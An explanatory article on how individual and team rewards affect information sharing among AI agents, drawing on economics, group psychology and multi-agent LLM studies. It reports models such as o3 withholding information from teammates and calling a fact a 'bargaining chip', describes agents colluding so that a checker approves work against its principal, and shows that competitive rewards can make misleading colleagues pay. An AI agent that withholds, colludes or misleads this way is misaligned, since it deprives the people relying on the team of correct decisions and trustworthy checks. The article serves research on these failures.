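# Individual and team rewards for sharing information among AI agents

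## What does it mean to reward an agent alone or as part of a team?

When several AI agents work on the same question, each can be rewarded for its own answer, for how well it does compared with the others, or for the group's result. The choice matters most when the agents know different things, because the group can use everything its members know only if they tell one another. Economists have studied the same choice in relation to pay, and psychologists have studied how people in groups share facts or fail to share them.

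An agent is a decision-maker that receives information, sends messages and gives an answer. In recent work the agents are usually language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, while in older experiments they are people. Developers use groups of agents to answer a question several times, debate it, or check each other's work, and some of these groups are now organized like small firms. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one model to fill every role in such a firm, where a chief executive hires up to eight specialists and all of them talk over a message board.

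Suppose a company asks three agents, X, Y and Z, which of two suppliers to sign with, A or B. X has read the contracts, Y the delivery records and Z the customer complaints, so each has information the others lack. They can message each other before each gives an answer, and the company goes with the majority.

### Four rewards in one formula

Most of the rewards that a designer might give agent *i* fit one line:

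$$R_i = a\,s_i + b\,T - c\,\bar{s}_{-i} - k\,m_i$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the agent's own answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $T$ is 1 if the team's answer is right, and $\bar{s}_{-i}$ is the share of the other agents who answered correctly. The last term is a penalty for talking, $k$ for each of the agent's $m_i$ messages. Over many questions, the ones and zeros average out to accuracies. The designer chooses the nonnegative weights $a$, $b$ and $c$.

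If only $a$ is above zero, the agent has an absolute individual reward. X earns $a$ for a right answer, whatever Y and Z do. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game with payoffs of this kind, in which ten agents need pieces of information that other agents hold. An agent's payoff counts only the tasks it completes itself. Passing on a piece of information doesn't change the sender's payoff, so an agent that cared only about its own payoff would have no reason to send it or to refuse.

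A relative reward has both $a$ and $c$ above zero, so an agent's reward falls when the others do better. Suppose $a = c = 1$ and messages are free. If X alone is right, X earns 1 while Y and Z each lose a half. If all three are right, nobody earns anything. The three rewards always add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game. An agent's reward also falls when others do better in a tournament, or when everyone with a right answer splits a fixed prize. People ordinarily call both absolute and relative rewards "individual", which causes a good deal of confusion.

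With a team reward, only $b$ is above zero, and every member receives the same amount, even one whose own answer was wrong. Zarov and colleagues train their agents this way. They add up what the whole organisation earned on a task and use that total to adjust the model's behaviour in every role, apart from a few penalties for botched tool calls and for hiring too few specialists. They do not attempt credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent's action contributed to the joint result. The joint result does not have to be a single answer. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) defines a version in which each agent's reward is the sum of all the agents' individual rewards.

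A mixed reward puts weight on both $a$ and $b$. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) uses a typical one, which adds a weighted team reward to a local reward for each agent's own role. When one agent writes a program and another writes tests for it, the team reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the program passes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of how developers train such teams, calls hybrid rewards "the default in practice", though its hybrids also include bonuses for things like speed. In every hybrid it reviewed, the developers set the weights by hand.

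Yadav and colleagues deliberately set the message cost $k$ to zero. Zarov and colleagues charge no fee for a message either, but they stop each task at a deadline (two hours early in training, just over five by the end), so time spent on messages leaves an agent less time for the work. *Incentives That Induce Task-Related Effort, Helping, and Knowledge Sharing in Workgroups*, an economic analysis of pay in firms, separates helping a colleague, which takes effort, from sharing knowledge with one. The same distinction applies to X, which can tell Y about a clause in the contract with little effort but needs more to read Y's delivery records as well.

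### What can go wrong

Four kinds of failure come up again and again in work on such groups.

- Withholding is keeping back relevant information that one could pass on. The team then gets a question wrong that it had the facts to get right.
- Herding is following other agents' answers in place of one's own information. Three matching answers may then carry the evidence of only one, and when agents answer in turn the copying can run down the whole line, which economists call an informational cascade.
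- Free riding is leaving the effort to others while taking a share of the reward. Whoever runs the team pays for three agents and gets the work of two.
- Collusion is agents serving each other's rewards at the expense of the person or system they answer to. If Z's job is to check X's work and both earn more when Z approves it, Z's approval tells the company nothing.

None of these words implies a motive. An agent can withhold a fact because doing so earns it more reward or because it did not consider that the others might lack it, and its behavior looks the same from outside in both cases.

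Herding makes a majority vote less accurate. Suppose each of the three agents, working alone, is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. A majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time, 8.4 percentage points more than any single agent. If Y and Z copy X instead, the vote is unanimous, which looks reassuring, but it is right only 70% of the time.

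However, voting helps only if the agents are right more often than not. If three independent agents are each right 30% of the time, their majority is right just 21.6% of the time. The team then has to pool its facts, because voting makes it less accurate than a single agent.

### The hidden profile

Psychologists study this situation with a task called a hidden profile, in which the facts that everyone holds point to a wrong option and the group can identify the right one only by pooling its private facts. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the task, and the version below uses a distribution of facts from that study for the three agents and two suppliers. Each *a* is a fact in favour of A, each *b* is a fact in favour of B, and all of them have equal weight.

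| Who | Facts for supplier A | Facts for supplier B | Better-looking choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | A |

Each agent sees three facts that favor A and four that favor B, so without discussion all three vote for B. If they share everything they know, they have seven facts for A and four for B.

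In Stasser and Titus's experiment, university students read descriptions of three invented candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. In 18 groups every member read the full descriptions, and 83% of those groups chose A. In another 38 groups the researchers split up the facts so that each member saw only two of A's eight good points but all four of A's bad ones. The members of each group still had all eight good points between them, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

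Discussion strengthened the preference for Candidate B instead of correcting it. Among students whose partial descriptions all favoured B, 61% preferred B before they talked and 75% afterwards. Only seven of the groups with split information chose A, and each of those started with at least two members who already preferred A.

Stasser and Titus's explanation is that people argue for the option they already prefer, and that a fact several members hold has more chances to come up. As a rough illustration, if each member who holds a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members hold comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one member holds.

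Nothing in the set-up gave these students a reason to withhold information. They took part to meet a course requirement, and the researchers had warned them that their group-mates might have different information. A 2012 meta-analysis, summarised by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience*, found the same pattern across many such studies. Groups talked much more about facts that everyone had than about facts that only one member had, and they found the right answer less often when the facts were split among members.

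Language models also have trouble with this task. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested 15 models on 65 hidden profiles they had written. Groups whose agents each held only some of the facts were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Poor sharing on its own is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a reward. To show that a reward caused it, researchers need to compare the group with another that has the same facts but a different reward.

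### Telling a model about a reward, and training it on one

That comparison is harder to make with language models than with people, because researchers "reward" a model in two quite different ways.

A prompted incentive is a reward that the experimenter describes in the model's instructions, such as a point for every correct answer. The description is only more text for the model to respond to. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the model receives no points that it could spend.

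A trained reward is a score that developers use in reinforcement learning. The model tries a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that whatever preceded a high score becomes more likely. The model may never read a description of the reward. Training responds to the scores the model actually got, even if it got them in ways the developers did not foresee.

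Offering a model a reward in its prompt does not reliably change how it behaves. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that offering models a tip or threatening them made no meaningful difference to their results on hard academic tests. Answers to individual questions sometimes changed a lot, but unpredictably. Other experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cooperated often in this game and hardly reacted when the payoffs changed.

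Models can also react to changes that should make no difference. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds each with five commercial models, and multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Scaling all the penalties together doesn't change which choices are better for a player, but cooperation still shifted substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. When every penalty shown was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more after reading "You are selfish" than after reading "You are cooperative". A result from one prompt with one set of numbers may well be specific to those numbers.

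Training a model on a reward can change its behavior in ways that describing the reward in a prompt does not. Piche and colleagues took several openly available models, which start out inclined to cooperate, and trained each on its own payoff in three two-player games: a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. In all three, the average payoff fell to the level that greedy players get, even though nobody had instructed the models to be greedy. An experimenter who had only described the same payoffs to the models before this training could easily have concluded that individual rewards are harmless.

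In these games, a player gains by taking from the other, so training can produce selfish behavior. Under an absolute individual reward for a right answer, X gains nothing from Y's mistake, so Piche and colleagues' result does not show that training on that reward would make X secretive. Training can also reward sharing directly. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), agents earn reward for passing on facts that help their teammates find the right option.

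### The common expectation

Most people who think about these choices start by guessing that agents rewarded individually will keep what they know to themselves. They expect agents rewarded as a team to share what they know, but also to defer to one another or cover for one another.

*The Effect of Incentives on Knowledge Sharing in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Taylor, 2006) gives some support for the first half. In the study, 36 accounting students searched spreadsheets for errors and could help each other in a chat room. Some were paid as a group, some by piece rate (a set amount per unit of the student's own output) and some in a tournament. The students on group pay shared more than those on either other scheme. The sample is small, and typing out help presumably took time away from a student's own search, so the piece-rate students may have shared less to save time rather than to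 guard secrets.

The guess also omits the difference between the piece rate, which is an absolute individual reward, and the tournament, which is a relative one. Suppose X's clue turns Y's wrong answer into a right one and leaves X's own answer unchanged. Apart from the cost of the message, X's reward stays the same under the piece rate but falls by $c/2$ under the tournament.

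## When does an individual reward make it pay to withhold information?

The reward formula can show when sharing pays under each kind of reward. Suppose X has a fact that it could send to Y. The message may raise three probabilities: that Y answers correctly, that the team does, and, if Y sends something useful back, that X does. Call these increases δ, τ and ρ. With *n* agents, the change in X's expected reward is

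$$\Delta R_X = a\rho + b\tau - \frac{c\,\delta}{n-1} - k$$

To begin with, suppose Y has nothing to send back, so ρ is zero.

Under an absolute individual reward, *b* and *c* are zero too, which leaves only −*k*, the reward X loses by sending a message. If *k* is zero, X earns the same whether it sends the message or stays silent. If *k* is positive, X does better to stay silent, even when the fact would save Y from a mistake. Under a relative reward, sending the message loses X *c*δ/(*n* − 1) in addition to any *k*, so X should keep the fact to itself. Under a team reward, X gains *b*τ and should send the message whenever *b*τ is larger than *k*.

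Suppose X and Z are each right 70% of the time, Y is right 50% of the time, and learning a fact that X knows would raise Y to 80%. Their mistakes are independent, and the team goes with the majority. Under a relative reward with *c* = 1, sending Y the fact lowers X's expected reward by 0.3/2, or 0.15. Under a team reward with *b* = 1, Y's vote matters only when X and Z disagree, which happens 42% of the time, so sending the fact raises X's expected reward by 0.42 × 0.3, or 0.126.

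The formula also covers mixtures of rewards. X still has a reason to share when an absolute individual reward is added to a team reward, because *a* multiplies ρ, which is zero here, and X still gains *b*τ. Adding a relative reward works against sharing. With the figures above, X should send a free message only if *b* is more than about 1.2 times *c*. Li, Drake and Chen (2025) discuss pay schemes of this kind, which add a tournament to group pay. Workers in these schemes can share useful information, sabotage colleagues to win the tournament, or just work harder.

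Even when team members aren't competing, the incentives that make them work hard can interfere with sharing the information the team needs for its decisions. Adrian and Möller show this in *Self‐managed work teams*, using an economic model in which members do different kinds of tasks. In the model, pay differences between members make sharing worse.

### Sharing in the hidden profile

In the hidden profile with suppliers A and B, each of the three agents holds two facts in favor of A that the others lack. Suppose that all three decide at the same time whether to send both of their facts to everyone or send nothing, and that each then picks the supplier with more facts in its favor.

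If only X sends its facts, Y and Z count five facts for A against four for B and switch to A, the correct choice. X receives nothing, so it still counts three against four and picks B. If two or three agents send their facts, everyone picks A.

The table gives the change in X's reward when X sends its facts instead of keeping them, with free messages.

| How many of the other two send | Absolute reward | Relative reward | Team reward |
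|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −*c* | +*b* |
| One | 0 | −*c*/2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the relative reward, X never gains by sending, whatever Y and Z do. Yet if *a* is larger than *c*, all three agents do better when everyone sends (*a* − *c* each) than when nobody does (zero each), which makes this a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Under the team reward, X has a reason to send only if it expects the others not to, so even a small penalty for sending would give each agent a reason to rely on another to send.

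The zeros under the absolute reward mean that X's reward is the same whether it shares or stays silent. Its choice must therefore depend on something else, such as its instructions, its habits or a preference for winning.

### Why rivals may share anyway

So far Y has had nothing to offer, but if X's message brings a useful reply, ρ is above zero and sharing can benefit X even under an individual reward. With an absolute reward, X should send the message when *a*ρ is larger than *k*. With a relative reward, the reply also has to make up for the help X has given Y.

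But Y already has X's fact when it decides whether to reply, so a selfish Y replies only if it expects something further from X. In 2008, the economist Jeremy Stein worked out the conditions under which rivals can keep such an exchange going, and Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung (2019) based an experiment on his model in *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information*.

In the model, two competing firms take turns. On its turn, a firm comes up with a new idea with probability *p*, then either shares it or keeps it. The exchange ends as soon as a firm has no new idea or keeps one. A firm with *n* ideas has costs of β^*n*, where β is between 0 and 1, so each idea cuts costs by less than the one before. The firms compete for a fraction θ of their customers, and a firm makes money from these customers only if it has more ideas than its rival. Each firm has the rest of its customers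 to itself, and every idea adds to its profit from them, whatever the rival knows.

A firm that keeps an idea gets a one-idea lead among the contested customers. A firm that shares gives up the lead, but more ideas may come back. If each firm expects the other to go on sharing, sharing is the better choice when

$$(1-\theta)\,\frac{p\beta}{1-p\beta} \ge \theta, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad p\beta \ge \theta$$

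The left side of the first inequality is the value of the ideas still to come, and the right side is the value of the lead. Both shrink at the same rate as ideas accumulate, so the condition is the same on every turn. Rivals can therefore share if new ideas are likely enough and competition is mild enough.

Rivals will trade ideas only if two further conditions hold. First, each firm must expect the other to reciprocate. A firm that expects nothing back should keep its first idea to itself, however large *p* is, so mutual silence is also stable. Second, the firms must not know which turn will be the last. If they knew, the firm with the last turn would keep its idea, the other firm would foresee this and keep the one before, and so on back to the first turn. Three agents that exchange one round of messages about one question and never meet again have no later exchanges in which sharing could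 be repaid.

Ganglmair and colleagues had 100 students in Dallas play the game as fund managers who swap investment ideas. They set θ to 3/8 and β to 3/4, and gave each player a 50% or a 90% chance of a new idea. When both players had a 90% chance, the player who moved first shared the opening idea in 89% of matches. When both had a 50% chance, which makes *p*β equal to θ, the first player shared it in 59%. When one player had a 90% chance and the other a 50% chance, the first player shared it in 81% of matches if the rival had the 90% chance and in 63% if the rival had the 50% chance.

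The players also estimated how likely the rival was to share back. Players whose estimate was ten percentage points higher were 5.6% to 6.3% more likely to share. A ten-point rise in the rival's chance of having an idea made sharing 3.4% to 6.1% more likely. Ganglmair and colleagues conclude that a rival's intentions matter more than its ability. However, the two ranges overlap, and the experimenters set the rival's ability but only asked players what they expected. People who like to share may also expect more sharing from others.

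Players are less likely to start an exchange when they have much more to share than their rival. *When Goliath Shares with David* (Ganglmair and Holcomb, 2026) used the same game but let some players start with several ideas and share them all at once. In the model, the better-informed player should refuse to start an exchange if its lead is more than 2.67 ideas. Players who held three ideas started the exchange 94.7% of the time when the rival had two, and 64.4% of the time when the rival had none. Once an exchange had started, the size of the original gap did not significantly affect whether it continued.

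The model predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but people shared more than it predicts. According to the model, nobody with a lead of three should have spoken first, yet some did. Under a relative reward, the agent that knows the most also has the most to lose by speaking first, and it may be the one the team most needs to hear from.

### A prize for the first right answer

*The dynamics of costly information sharing, falsification and accuracy* (Berg, Chen and Kantarcioglu, 2013) compared a tournament with a team reward. Pairs of players tried to fill in a database of four entries, each recording whether people with certain characteristics were "targets". In the simplest version, each player held two of the entries and could send either or both to the other player, at $1 apiece. In the tournament, the first player to get the whole database right received $24. Under the team reward,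 both players received $12 if either of them got it right. A hundred people played 64 rounds, with a new partner after every 16.

A player who receives no information has to guess two yes-or-no values and gets both right a quarter of the time. If we assume that each player is equally likely to finish first when both have the right answer, X's expected earnings per round are as follows.

| X sends | Y sends | X earns in the tournament | X earns under the team reward |
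|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | $5.25 | $5.25 |
| Both entries | Nothing | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| Nothing | Both entries | $21.00 | $12.00 |
| Both entries | Both entries | $10.00 | $10.00 |

In the tournament, X does better by withholding information whatever Y does, so selfish players would send nothing if the game lasted one round. Yet two players who share information earn almost twice as much as two who withhold it.

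The real players did share information in the tournament, passing on an average of 1.28 of their two entries, compared with 1.62 under the team reward. In another version, each player held four entries, drawn at random so that some overlapped with the other player's, and the averages were 1.14 and 1.72. The relative reward therefore cut sharing by between a fifth and a third. It also lowered accuracy. About half of the answers were right in the tournament, and the team reward raised that share by 15 to 20 percentage points.

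Reciprocity sustained sharing under both kinds of reward. For each extra entry players received in one round, they sent roughly 0.2 to 0.4 more in the next. Players under the team reward also punished bad behavior more. In the simplest version, they sent noticeably less to a partner who had just sent them something false, while players in the tournament hardly reacted.

False entries were uncommon overall but far more frequent in the tournament. Under a relative reward, an agent can earn more by misleading its colleagues as well as by keeping quiet. In the reward formula, a message that makes Y *less* likely to be right has a negative δ, so a relative reward raises X's payoff for sending it. For example, if Y sends both entries and believes what X sends back, X expects $23 from sending one false entry and $21 from sending nothing. Berg and colleagues argue that lying is never profitable in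 this game because silence costs less, which is true against a rival who sees through the lie.

### A prize that the right answers divide

*Intergroup Competition Mitigates Effects of Reward Structure on Preference-Consistency Bias* (De Dreu, de Wilde and Ten Velden, 2021) reports the experiment that people are most likely to cite for the claim that individual rewards harm group decisions. The experiment used real money and put 309 students into 103 groups of three, each of which had to choose the best of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The task was a hidden profile, in which each student's own folder made the best candidate, C, look the worst, and only the pooled facts put C ahead. The students read for 15 minutes, discussed the candidates by typed chat for up to 20, and then made a private choice as well as a joint one.

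A group earned €15 if its joint choice was right. Some groups split the money equally. In the others, only members whose private choice was also right got a share, which the researchers called an individual reward.

| Members whose private choice is right | Equal split: each member gets | "Individual" reward: each correct member gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €5 | €15 |
| 2 | €5 | €7.50 |
| 3 | €5 | €5 |

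Suppose X and the group have both chosen C. If Y and Z also chose C privately, X gets €5. If Z privately stuck with another candidate, X gets €7.50. X's pay falls when Z does better, so this is a relative reward.

The prize is also partly a team reward, because nobody earns anything from it unless the joint choice is right, so withholding is risky. Suppose that full sharing would certainly bring X €5, and that keeping facts from Z would bring X €7.50 if the group still chose C and nothing if it didn't. Withholding then earns X more on average only if the group would still choose C more than two-thirds of the time. Groups with incomplete facts seldom do that well on a hidden profile. X also couldn't have known before the discussion that C was the right answer. A student who cared only about the money would therefore have had good reason to share.

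Even so, the reward made a large difference. 12% of the groups with the divided prize chose C, compared with 52% of those with the equal split. The students with the divided prize also rated themselves as somewhat more competitive toward their group, although their average was just 2.99 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.45 for the others.

The divided prize made discussions more one-sided. Under it, students mentioned an average of 5.7 facts each against their original favorite, compared with 9.5 under the equal split. For facts supporting the favorite, the averages were 8.6 and 10.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students with the divided prize argued for their own candidate and left out many of the facts against that candidate. They do not seem to have withheld private facts in particular, because the mix of private and common facts did not depend on the reward.

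De Dreu and colleagues also had some groups compete with another group. A second €15 went to whichever group chose C, or to the faster one if both did, and the winners always split it equally. Among the competing groups, 41% of those with the divided prize chose C, close to the 50% of those with the equal split. Discussions were no longer more one-sided with the divided prize than with the equal split.

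The researchers suggest that an outside rival draws attention away from rivalry inside the group. Students in competing groups did describe themselves as less competitive toward their groupmates. In the reward formula, the second prize added a team reward to a relative one, which should favor sharing. The amount of money probably matters less, since groups without a rival had a 50% chance of the extra payment.

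The evidence for this rescue is weaker than the percentages make it seem, because there were only about 25 groups in each condition. The test of whether competition changed the effect of the reward gave a p-value of 0.032, but it was a test for a change in only one direction. A test for a change in either direction would have given about 0.064, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

### Competition without a prize

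Psychologists have also led people to withhold information with no prize to divide, just by changing how they understood their goal. In two experiments reported in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera (2009) gave groups of three a hidden profile about a road accident. They told some groups to make the best decision as a group, and others to make the best decision as individual members. They designed and analyzed the second instruction as competition, where one member's success comes at the expense of the rest, although it could also be read as an absolute goal.

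The competing members passed on fewer of their private facts, but there was no significant difference for facts that everyone had. This selective withholding did not appear in the pilot experiment. A likely reason is that Toma and Butera told people which of their facts were private, so they knew which ones to withhold, whereas De Dreu and colleagues told students only that their information would differ.

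The competing groups also made worse decisions. Their members were less willing to argue against their own or others' first choices, and this reluctance, rather than withholding, accounted statistically for the worse decisions. The second experiment found the same pattern and linked both withholding and the reluctance to argue to mistrust. Two research teams using different tasks have therefore traced most of the damage to one-sided argument, which a designer could miss by checking only whether the agents had passed on their private facts.

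*Cooperation Versus Competition Effects on Information Sharing and Use in Group Decision-Making* (Toma and Butera, 2015) reviews other experiments of this kind, one of which comes close to comparing a relative goal with an absolute one. In that 2007 experiment by Poortvliet and colleagues, pairs of people exchanged their rankings of 12 items in a survival exercise. Some had the goal of outperforming others, and the rest had the goal of doing the task well. Both goals were individual, but the people who wanted to outperform others were less willing to reveal their true ranking and made more use of the good information they received.

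Another experiment in the review fits the reward formula less well. Steinel and colleagues had people photograph celebrities, and each player had some of the information about where and when the celebrities would appear. People were rewarded either for the group's total number of pictures or for their own. As described, the individual reward was absolute, so nobody should have gained from another player's failure. Yet people rewarded for their own pictures shared less than those rewarded as a group, especially important facts and facts only they had, and they lied more. Perhaps they saw the others as competitors for the same shots. Toma and Butera take the result as evidence of competitive motives, which people may bring to a task even when the reward is not competitive.

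School grades seem to have a similar effect. In *Grading Hampers Cooperative Information Sharing in Group Problem Solving*, Hayek, Toma and colleagues asked 162 students at a Swiss university to solve the road-accident case in groups of three, and had usable recordings for 42 of the 54 groups. They told some groups that they would film the discussion and grade each member's contribution from 1 to 6, the usual Swiss scale. They told other groups that they would only film, or do neither. The graded groups devoted less of their discussion to private facts and more to facts that everyone already had. The effect did not appear in groups that expected only to be filmed, so being watched cannot explain it.

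The grade was formally an absolute reward, since one student's grade did not depend on another's. Sharing a private fact that helped solve the case was also an obvious way to earn a good grade. But students know grades mainly as a way of ranking people, and the researchers designed the study around that meaning. In a second experiment, they only primed students with the idea of grades and again found less sharing of private facts. Payoffs can't easily explain that result. It suggests that people respond to what an individual reward usually means in their lives as well as to how it works in the experiment.

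Super, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Group rewards, group composition and information sharing*, found that pay based on the group's performance increased the sharing of facts scattered among its members, which improved the group's performance. Part of the effect came from longer discussions, particularly in groups whose members scored low on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes warmth and cooperation. Group pay also increased sharing in groups low on openness to experience. People who are already inclined to cooperate may therefore need a team reward less.

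### Which individual rewards have researchers tested?

Sorted by the kind of individual reward, the evidence is lopsided.

| Experiment | Individual reward or goal | Kind | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and colleagues | A share of €15, smaller when others are right | Relative, with a team condition | Equal split |
| Berg and colleagues | $24 for the first right answer | Relative | $12 for both players |
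| Ganglmair and colleagues | Profit that depends partly on having more ideas than the rival | Partly relative | The same reward, with different abilities |
| Ganglmair and Holcomb | The same profit rule | Partly relative | The same reward, with different head starts |
| Toma and Butera | Best decision as an individual, as a competition | Relative, by instruction | Best decision as a group |
| Poortvliet and colleagues | Outperforming others, or doing the task well | Relative, or absolute | Each other |
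| Steinel and colleagues | Number of one's own pictures | Apparently absolute | The group's number |
| Hayek and colleagues | Grade for one's own contribution | Absolute on paper | No grade |
| Taylor | Piece rate, or tournament | Absolute, or relative | Group pay |

The table omits the experiment by Super and colleagues because its finding concerns a team reward. The clearest losses from individual pay come from relative rewards, in the experiments by De Dreu and colleagues and by Berg and colleagues. These experiments are good evidence that people share less when a colleague's success costs them money, but poor evidence about paying each agent for its own accuracy, which is what many designers mean by individual rewards.

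The results for absolute rewards conflict. In Poortvliet and colleagues' experiment, people who only wanted to do well were more open than people who wanted to win. But the photographers and the graded students withheld information even though they apparently had nothing to gain from doing so. Taylor's piece-rate result doesn't resolve this conflict, because helping probably took time.

None of these experiments combines a hidden profile, free messages and a cash reward that depends only on one's own answer. De Dreu and colleagues' design would combine all three if it had one more condition, in which each member whose private choice was right received €5, whatever the others or the group chose. If those groups found the best candidate about half the time, as the groups with the equal split did, rivalry would be the likely cause of the failures under the divided prize. If they found that candidate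 only about an eighth of the time, people hold back when they are paid individually even when others' success doesn't reduce their own reward, and removing the competition would not be enough to fix the problem.

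## Do language-model agents withhold information from one another?

Language models often fail to tell each other what they know, for three plausible reasons. An agent may get a higher reward by staying silent. Training may have left it inclined to bargain or guard information regardless of the reward. It may also lack skill, and either not realize that others need a fact or get the details wrong when trying to send it.

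These explanations make different predictions. If agents withhold information because of incentives, changing the reward should change how much they share. If they withhold out of habit, they should do so even when they gain nothing by it. If they lack skill, making the task easier should help, and changing the reward should do little.

### Silence without rivalry

Li and colleagues gave hidden profiles to groups of models. The results are a useful baseline because no agent could earn anything by withholding information, yet the groups did far worse than a single agent with all the facts.

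To find out where the groups went wrong, the researchers added everything each agent knew to its first message on 18 of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the models could evidently use the facts once an agent had mentioned them. Adding a "secretary" agent that summarized the discussion after each round helped less, raising accuracy to 24% and 71% respectively, because a summary can't include a fact that no agent has mentioned.

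Selfishness doesn't seem to explain why the agents withhold information, because asking them to cooperate barely changed their scores. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on three tasks where groups normally scored 23%. Groups told to be cooperative scored 20%, and groups told to be very cooperative scored 24%. Telling the agents that their information differed raised the score to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. A single agent with all the facts scored 73%, so even telling the agents to share everything closed only about half of the gap.

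A simple procedure worked far better, without rewarding the agents for sharing. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the best evidence and voted. On the 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 4% to 80% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Some models also did much better than others without help. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents reached 67% on the full set of tasks, and in the transcripts they point out facts that are new to them and ask for more. Weaker groups tended to agree on an option before anyone had mentioned the decisive facts. Lack of skill explains this pattern well.

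### Sharing when it costs nothing

In a hidden profile, an agent has to guess what information the others lack. Yadav and colleagues removed this guesswork in a simulation where ten agents work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. At the start, 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and budgets, are divided among the agents. A public directory lists who holds what. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four specific pieces. On each turn, agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like, and they keep a copy of whatever they send.

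A finished task adds $10,000 to the revenue of the agent that submits it. An agent neither gains nor loses revenue by sharing information, but each is instructed to maximize the revenue of the whole system and cooperate with the others, so it should share.

Under the best policy, each agent asks every holder for every missing piece, sends whatever others ask for, and submits each task as soon as it is complete. An agent can request pieces in one round and submit the task in the next, so it can finish its two tasks about every two rounds. Over ten of these two-round cycles, ten agents should therefore finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204, which the researchers took as the ceiling.

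When every agent in a group was the same model, how far the group fell short of the ceiling varied widely by model. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the ceiling, while o3-mini, a smaller and weaker model, reached 50%. Across the eight models, general ability was not significantly related to output.

Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program made all the requests and the models decided whether to send anything. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully, and the models only had to ask for pieces and submit tasks. The table gives output as a percentage of the ceiling.

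| Model | No automation | Program makes requests | Program sends information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

When the program sent the information, o3 and GPT-5-mini came close to the ceiling, which shows they could ask for what they needed and submit their tasks but had trouble sending information themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It sent information readily when the program made the requests but did badly when it had to make its own.

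Even partial withholding greatly hinders agents in this game because each task needs four pieces of information. Without automation, o3 answered 60% of requests truthfully. As a rough illustration, if each request had an independent 60% chance of success, all four pieces would arrive on the first attempt only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

### Were the models withholding on purpose?

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini failed mainly because they did not cooperate. However, automatic sending removes both the choice to send and the work of sending. To send a piece of information, an agent has to name the right recipient, copy the piece's name exactly and give its value, and it may have to handle many requests in one turn. A model that does this badly would get the same results as one that refuses to share.

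There is good reason to suspect that o3-mini withholds information from other agents. Without automation, it answered 95% of requests and reached half of the ceiling, but it fell to 17% when a program made the requests, with the same payoffs and instructions. However, the program sent requests to the listed holders of every missing piece, so o3-mini may have received more requests than it could handle.

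The agents' written reasoning also distinguishes o3 from o3-mini. On every turn, an agent had to write down "private thoughts" explaining its strategy, and the researchers searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1% of o3-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though the game had no market and nobody had suggested trading. In the runs that supplied these notes, o3-mini finished an average of 27 tasks, compared with 34 for o3. The two models had similarly poor results but seem to have failed for different reasons.

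Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its choice. Still, o3's notes fit its behavior, and they suggest a habit of treating information as something to trade.

Agents may also have withheld information partly because they had an incentive to do so. The game lasts 20 rounds, so an agent might get more in return by holding a piece back until the other agent offers something. But holding out gains nothing from partners who send whatever anyone asks for, and it goes against the instruction to maximize total revenue. When ten copies of o3 played together, the average agent finished between three and four of about 20 possible tasks.

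### What a small payment for sharing changed

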